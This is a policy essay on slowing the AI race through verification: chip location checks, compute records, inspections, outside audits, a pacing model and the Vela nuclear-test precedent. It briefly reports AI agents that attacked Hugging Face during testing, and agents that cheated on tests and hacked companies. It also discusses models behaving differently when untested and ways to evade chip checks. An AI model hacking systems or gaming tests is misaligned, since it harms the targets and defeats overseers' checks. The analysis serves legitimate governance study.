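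A leading laboratory can be more careful if it doesn't fear theft. Suppose it is a year ahead and wants to spend six months testing its next model. If nobody can steal the weights, it will still be about six months ahead when it finishes. If the chance of theft is 10 per cent each month, there is a 47 per cent chance that a rival will take the weights and eliminate its lead before the tests end. The laboratory then has a reason to skip the tests and use its lead while it lasts.

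But a secure lead is also worth more, so rivals may race harder to get it. Gan's laboratories stopped racing when they had to publish everything, because none of them could stay ahead. Protecting weights helps a laboratory stay ahead. This is more likely to slow a race if one laboratory is already well ahead and wants to be careful, and more likely to speed it up if several are close together and each hopes to pull away.

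Secrecy can also speed up a race by hiding how far each laboratory has progressed. If a laboratory tells fewer people about its work, or keeps a strong model inside the company for longer, its rivals may hurry because they think it is further ahead than it is, as the United States did when it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also find it harder to keep a slow pace when each can advance unseen.

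However, a company can protect its weights and still announce when it trains a stronger model, what the model can do and how much computing power the training took. Rivals would still need a reason to believe the announcement, and the company would not want to prove it by letting them inspect the weights.

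## Could competition in verification tools lower risk?

If an AI company announces that it is slowing down, its rivals have little reason to follow unless they can check that the announcement is true. Verification tools let outsiders check what an AI developer or a state is doing. Better tools would let each rival slow down with less fear that another was secretly pressing ahead. But the tools lower the shared risk only if someone acts on the results.

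Rivals who wanted to slow down together would need to know who holds large numbers of advanced chips, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether the safeguards that developers describe exist.

Large training runs are hard to hide, but a check that misses only a small share of a country's chips can still miss one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. If a chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. If a country has a million such chips and outsiders can account for 95 per cent of them, the other 50,000 could finish the same run in two months.

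### Chip location checks

The time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer.

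By December 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was preparing software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Data centre operators could choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably would not install it. Someone who managed to extract a chip's key could also put a small device near the server to respond in the chip's place.

A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, since Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict this, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

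### Records of computing use

Cloud companies track how many chips each customer rents and for how long so they can bill them, and these records could reveal a large training run. European Union law requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes $10^{25}$ operations. But a company that owns its chips keeps its own records and could leave out a run.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch such omissions. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, a short code that changes if the model does. An inspector would later pick some chips at random and ask the developer for records of a training run that would have produced the fingerprints saved on them. By repeating short stretches of that run, the inspector could tell whether the records were genuine.

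This is still closer to a research plan than to a product. It can't reveal anything about chips the inspector doesn't know exist. A limit on computing power also loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Much of today's training consists of letting a model practise tasks, which can look much like serving customers.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, compare the total with purchase records and electricity use, and put tamper-evident seals on the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses seals, cameras and visits to keep track of nuclear material, so the basic methods are mature. No agreement lets foreign inspectors use them in AI data centres.

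Inspectors who visit a data centre can see that the chips are there, but not what they were computing the week before. They also can't visit a site they don't know about, though the power supply and cooling equipment of a very large data centre are hard to hide from satellites. Countries and companies would worry that inspectors might steal model weights or learn about military work.

### Outside audits

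Auditors can test a model, read internal documents and interview staff, so they can check safeguards that chip records would not reveal. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could also track systems before release. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

Audits are the verification tool companies use most today, though they still lack a common standard. An auditor can confirm that a filter worked on the day of the test, but it is much harder to confirm that the company has no stronger model it didn't disclose, or that a model behaves equally well when nobody is testing it.

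### How much delay can a truce survive?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy makes it harder for the two firms to keep pacing along the safety threshold, because either can cheat by racing unseen until it deploys its system. The size of this effect depends on the lag of $L$ years between development and deployment.

With a constant hazard $\lambda$ above the threshold, the value of cheating, measured in years of current profit, simplifies to

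$$B(L) = \frac{1-e^{-aL}}{a} + \frac{e^{-aL}}{b}$$

where $a = r + \lambda - \alpha + \beta g$ and $b = r + \lambda - \alpha + \beta$. The first fraction is the profit made before the rival responds, and the second is the profit made afterwards. As before, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how a firm's profits respond to its own progress and its rival's, and $g$ is the speed of the safety threshold. The firms discount later profits at a rate $r$. Continued pacing is worth $1/(r - g(\alpha-\beta))$, and it can last only if cheating isn't worth more.

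In the earlier example, $\alpha$ was 0.4, $\beta$ was 0.3 and $g$ was 0.5. Suppose that $r$ is 0.2 and the hazard is 6 per cent a year. Pacing is then worth 6.67 years of profit. Cheating is worth 6.72 years if the lag is six months but only 6.48 if it is three months, so halving the lag makes pacing more profitable than cheating.

| Hazard, % a year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
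| 4 | None, because pacing fails even without a lag |
| 6 | 5 months |
| 8 | 16 months |
| 10 | 28 months |
| 15 | Almost 6 years |
| Above 20 | Any |

Verification therefore matters most when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing possible. At lower hazard levels verification achieves nothing, and at much higher levels the firms can hold back without it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before a company deploys them. But in their model, two firms already racing may keep racing however short the lag is, because neither wants to stop alone. The model also assumes that a system poses no danger until its developer deploys it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so in practice the lag may hide danger as well as progress.

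### Listening for nuclear tests

The United States once spent heavily on tools to check limits on nuclear testing that it had not yet agreed to. In 1959, DARPA, then called ARPA, started the Vela programme to detect nuclear explosions. One part developed satellites to watch for tests in the atmosphere and space. Another paid for research on earthquakes, because seismologists couldn't reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from a natural tremor. The seismic part also equipped more than 100 stations around the world with standard seismometers, and scientists everywhere could use the data.

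In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. Underground tests seemed to require on-site inspections, and the three countries left them out of the treaty largely because they couldn't agree on those inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three.

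Vela deserves only part of the credit for the treaty. The prospect of the satellites made it easier for American politicians to believe that they would catch a Soviet violation. But the first Vela satellites went up in October 1963, a few days after the treaty took effect, and public anger about radioactive fallout also pushed governments to sign.

Vela's seismic research proved useful much later. In 1974, the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because explosions of the same size produce stronger seismic signals in Soviet rock than in Nevada rock. In 1988, each country measured a test on the other's territory with its own instruments. The 1974 treaty took effect in 1990, with new rules for verification.

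The research also showed how a country could hide a nuclear test. In 1966, American scientists set off a small nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid rock. Even when a signal was detected, its cause could be unclear. In 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear test. A White House panel concluded that it probably wasn't one, and experts still disagree.

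A country could detect its rival's nuclear tests by investing in its own tools, because shock waves cross borders. An American seismometer in Norway could detect a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission, and Soviet scientists could build their own seismometers. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Satellites can find a large data centre, but an outsider needs equipment or people inside it to learn what its chips are doing. A country that develops a very good tool for this therefore can't use it unless its rival agrees to let it in.

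### A tool that only one side trusts

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. Even so, a Chinese official would have reason to object to American software that reports where a chip is, since similar software might be able to copy data or switch the chip off.

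China can also avoid a verification tool built into American chips by using other chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own, The Straits Times reports. The more they succeed, the less of China's computing power the tool can cover.

The seven conditions for a helpful race show the same problem:

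| Condition | Checks on chips and computing | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the hazard | No, but they can make a limit enforceable | No, but they can lead a developer to fix a fault |
| Buyers want it anyway | Hardly, since few want outsiders to track their chips | Some, mainly insurers and cautious customers |
| Spillovers | Large if the design is public | Large for published methods |
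| A rival's gain protects you | Only if you trust the tool too | Only if you see the results |
| Measurable quality | Fair for known chips, poor for hidden ones | Poor, because a clean report may only mean a lenient auditor |
| Local failures | No, because one hidden run can undo a whole agreement | Often, unless many auditors share a blind spot |
| Low dual use | No, the same tools can help with spying or sabotage | Partly, because auditors learn commercial secrets |

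Winning the race to build verification tools outright may be worth little. A Chinese household can use the best American solar panel without trusting the company that invented it. But the best American monitoring device is useful only if China lets it into a data centre and the United States believes that China hasn't tampered with it.

This suggests that rivals should compete to design verification tools that both sides can take apart and test. They could also compete to break each other's tools. A prize for the first team to fake a chip's location would test how well location checks work, much as the AI Cyber Challenge tested the ability to find software flaws. A tool that Chinese and American teams had both failed to fool would be easier for both governments to trust.

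### Who would pay?

The main customers for verification tools are governments that want to know what others are doing, whereas solar manufacturers could sell to people who wanted cheap electricity. ARPA could pay for Vela, its program to detect nuclear tests, out of a military budget. Part of the demand for chip checks now comes from American export controls, because a chipmaker might be able to sell to more countries if it could show that its chips stayed where they were sold.

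American efforts to keep chips away from China may fund tools, such as checks on a chip's location, that could later help verify an agreement with China. But China has good reason to reject a location check that was first used against it in a trade war.

AI companies have asked for public money, or at least public support. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By September, 1,386 people had signed it. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter.

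The letter argues that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and stresses that it is not a call to slow down now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the letter turns to Washington because no laboratory thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

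The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies think verification tools are missing, but weaker evidence that the companies would use them. An employee gives up little by signing, and asking the government to develop tools is easier than opening a data centre to inspectors. The companies could start some of the work without waiting for the government, for instance by testing Shavit's fingerprinting method on one of their own training runs.

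### Auditors who want to be hired again

Audits can be easier to sell, because a favorable report helps a company reassure clients and officials. That also creates a conflict of interest. If a company picks its own auditor, an auditor that would object to one release in ten may lose the contract to a rival that would object to one in a hundred. Competition then rewards leniency, and the public may be worse informed than with no audit.

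Auditors can misreport when the companies they check choose and pay them, but better rules can help. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found both in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

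AI audits would be harder to repeat than smoke measurements, because experts disagree about how to test for many dangers. The remedy can work with imperfect tests, as long as the company can't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome result and somebody checks the auditor's work. An insurer that has to pay for accidents would also want an honest audit.

Lawmakers in Illinois and California have tried to create demand for audits through legislation. A California bill would have required yearly independent audits of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under the law California passed a year later, large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, a much weaker requirement. Pressure for stronger rules has grown since. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the lead lawmakers behind three state laws,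 called that summer's reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking into companies a warning shot.

A law that requires audits guarantees auditors an income, but it doesn't make them strict. If developers still choose their own auditors, the law may just give lenient auditors more customers.

### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties or limit on speed.

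Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because auditing a laboratory's safeguards doesn't reduce what it gains by speeding up. The audits could still lower risk by leading to more or better safety research, though laboratories would undo part of that benefit by going faster. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but leave each laboratory free to choose its speed.

A promise to go slowly wouldn't be enough by itself either. Each laboratory would gain by speeding up from the pace of Gan's common rule, and a secret advance would improve its odds even more if its rivals were keeping their promise. A speed limit therefore has to be verified, and verification in turn needs a limit or some other way to act on the results.

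This seems to conflict with the idea that embedded evaluators could sustain pacing without any rule, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a cheat by racing, while Gan's laboratories can't react to each other. If real companies can react, an audit might slow the race without a speed limit, but only if rivals learn from it how far each company has got. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it may do little to shorten the lag.

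Publishing a few facts, such as the size of each company's largest training run, would bring the accord closer to what Fudenberg and Koh have in mind. It could also backfire, because companies may compete harder when they learn that they are almost level, as the models of races with public and private information showed.

The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. A joint promise to release products more slowly could look even more like a cartel, so a government that wanted one would need to make clear that it was legal.

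### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A country that is behind in a race may have little reason to accept checks on its work if all it gets in return is a promise that the leader will stay ahead safely. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology.

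Stafford and Trager take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. They think civilian help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they acknowledge that alliances with nuclear powers also kept the number down. Critics of the treaty worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology, and the same could happen if a leader shared AI research that turned out to be more useful for weapons than the leader expected.

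Money wouldn't work as well as knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard a lump sum, the laggard can take it and continue to race. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop once the laggard can no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. Sharing also saves both of them money, because they don't make the same discoveries twice, and it lets the laggard avoid the leader's mistakes.

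The bargain is possible only in some races. When modest advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When such advances are more valuable and the reward for winning is high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal, but if it is too close, it may prefer to race.

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring by either side. A leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it, so hiding it is expensive. That argument is weaker for a discovery most valuable when kept secret, such as a method for automating AI research. It's also unclear how to measure what each side owes. The draft suggests that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular findings on a schedule.

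This is less demanding than the full publication that stops the race in Gan's model, because the leader keeps part of its advantage. But it is almost the opposite of current American policy, which tries to keep China behind by withholding chips. As a compromise, the United States could offer chips instead of knowledge if China accepted checks on their location and use. Unlike knowledge, chips wear out and become outdated, so the United States could respond to a violation by ending the supply. That would make the offer safer for the United States but also less attractive to China.

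### The United States and China since September

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House expected the first talks by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

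On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be limited knowledge sharing, without a promise of restraint in return. Shared tests could later help auditors in both countries measure the same things.

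An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but it depends on each side being honest and knowing what its own systems have done. A government can't warn another about an incident that its companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump told other leaders there that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). That seems to rule out an international speed limit for now, and with it the most obvious use for verification tools.

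The most specific result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Compliance would be very difficult to check. A satellite can count missile silos, but it can't show whether a person decides to fire or just approves a computer's recommendation within two seconds. Even if inspectors examined the software, its owner could change it after they left.

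It makes sense to develop verification tools before there is a treaty, because they take years to build and negotiators tend to set limits only on what they can already check. Vela, the US program to detect nuclear tests, began four years before the test ban. American and Chinese engineers could start small, for example by jointly trying to verify a training run on a few hundred ordinary chips. Each side would bring its own instruments, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear tests in 1988. Neither country would have to slow its AI development or reveal a frontier model.
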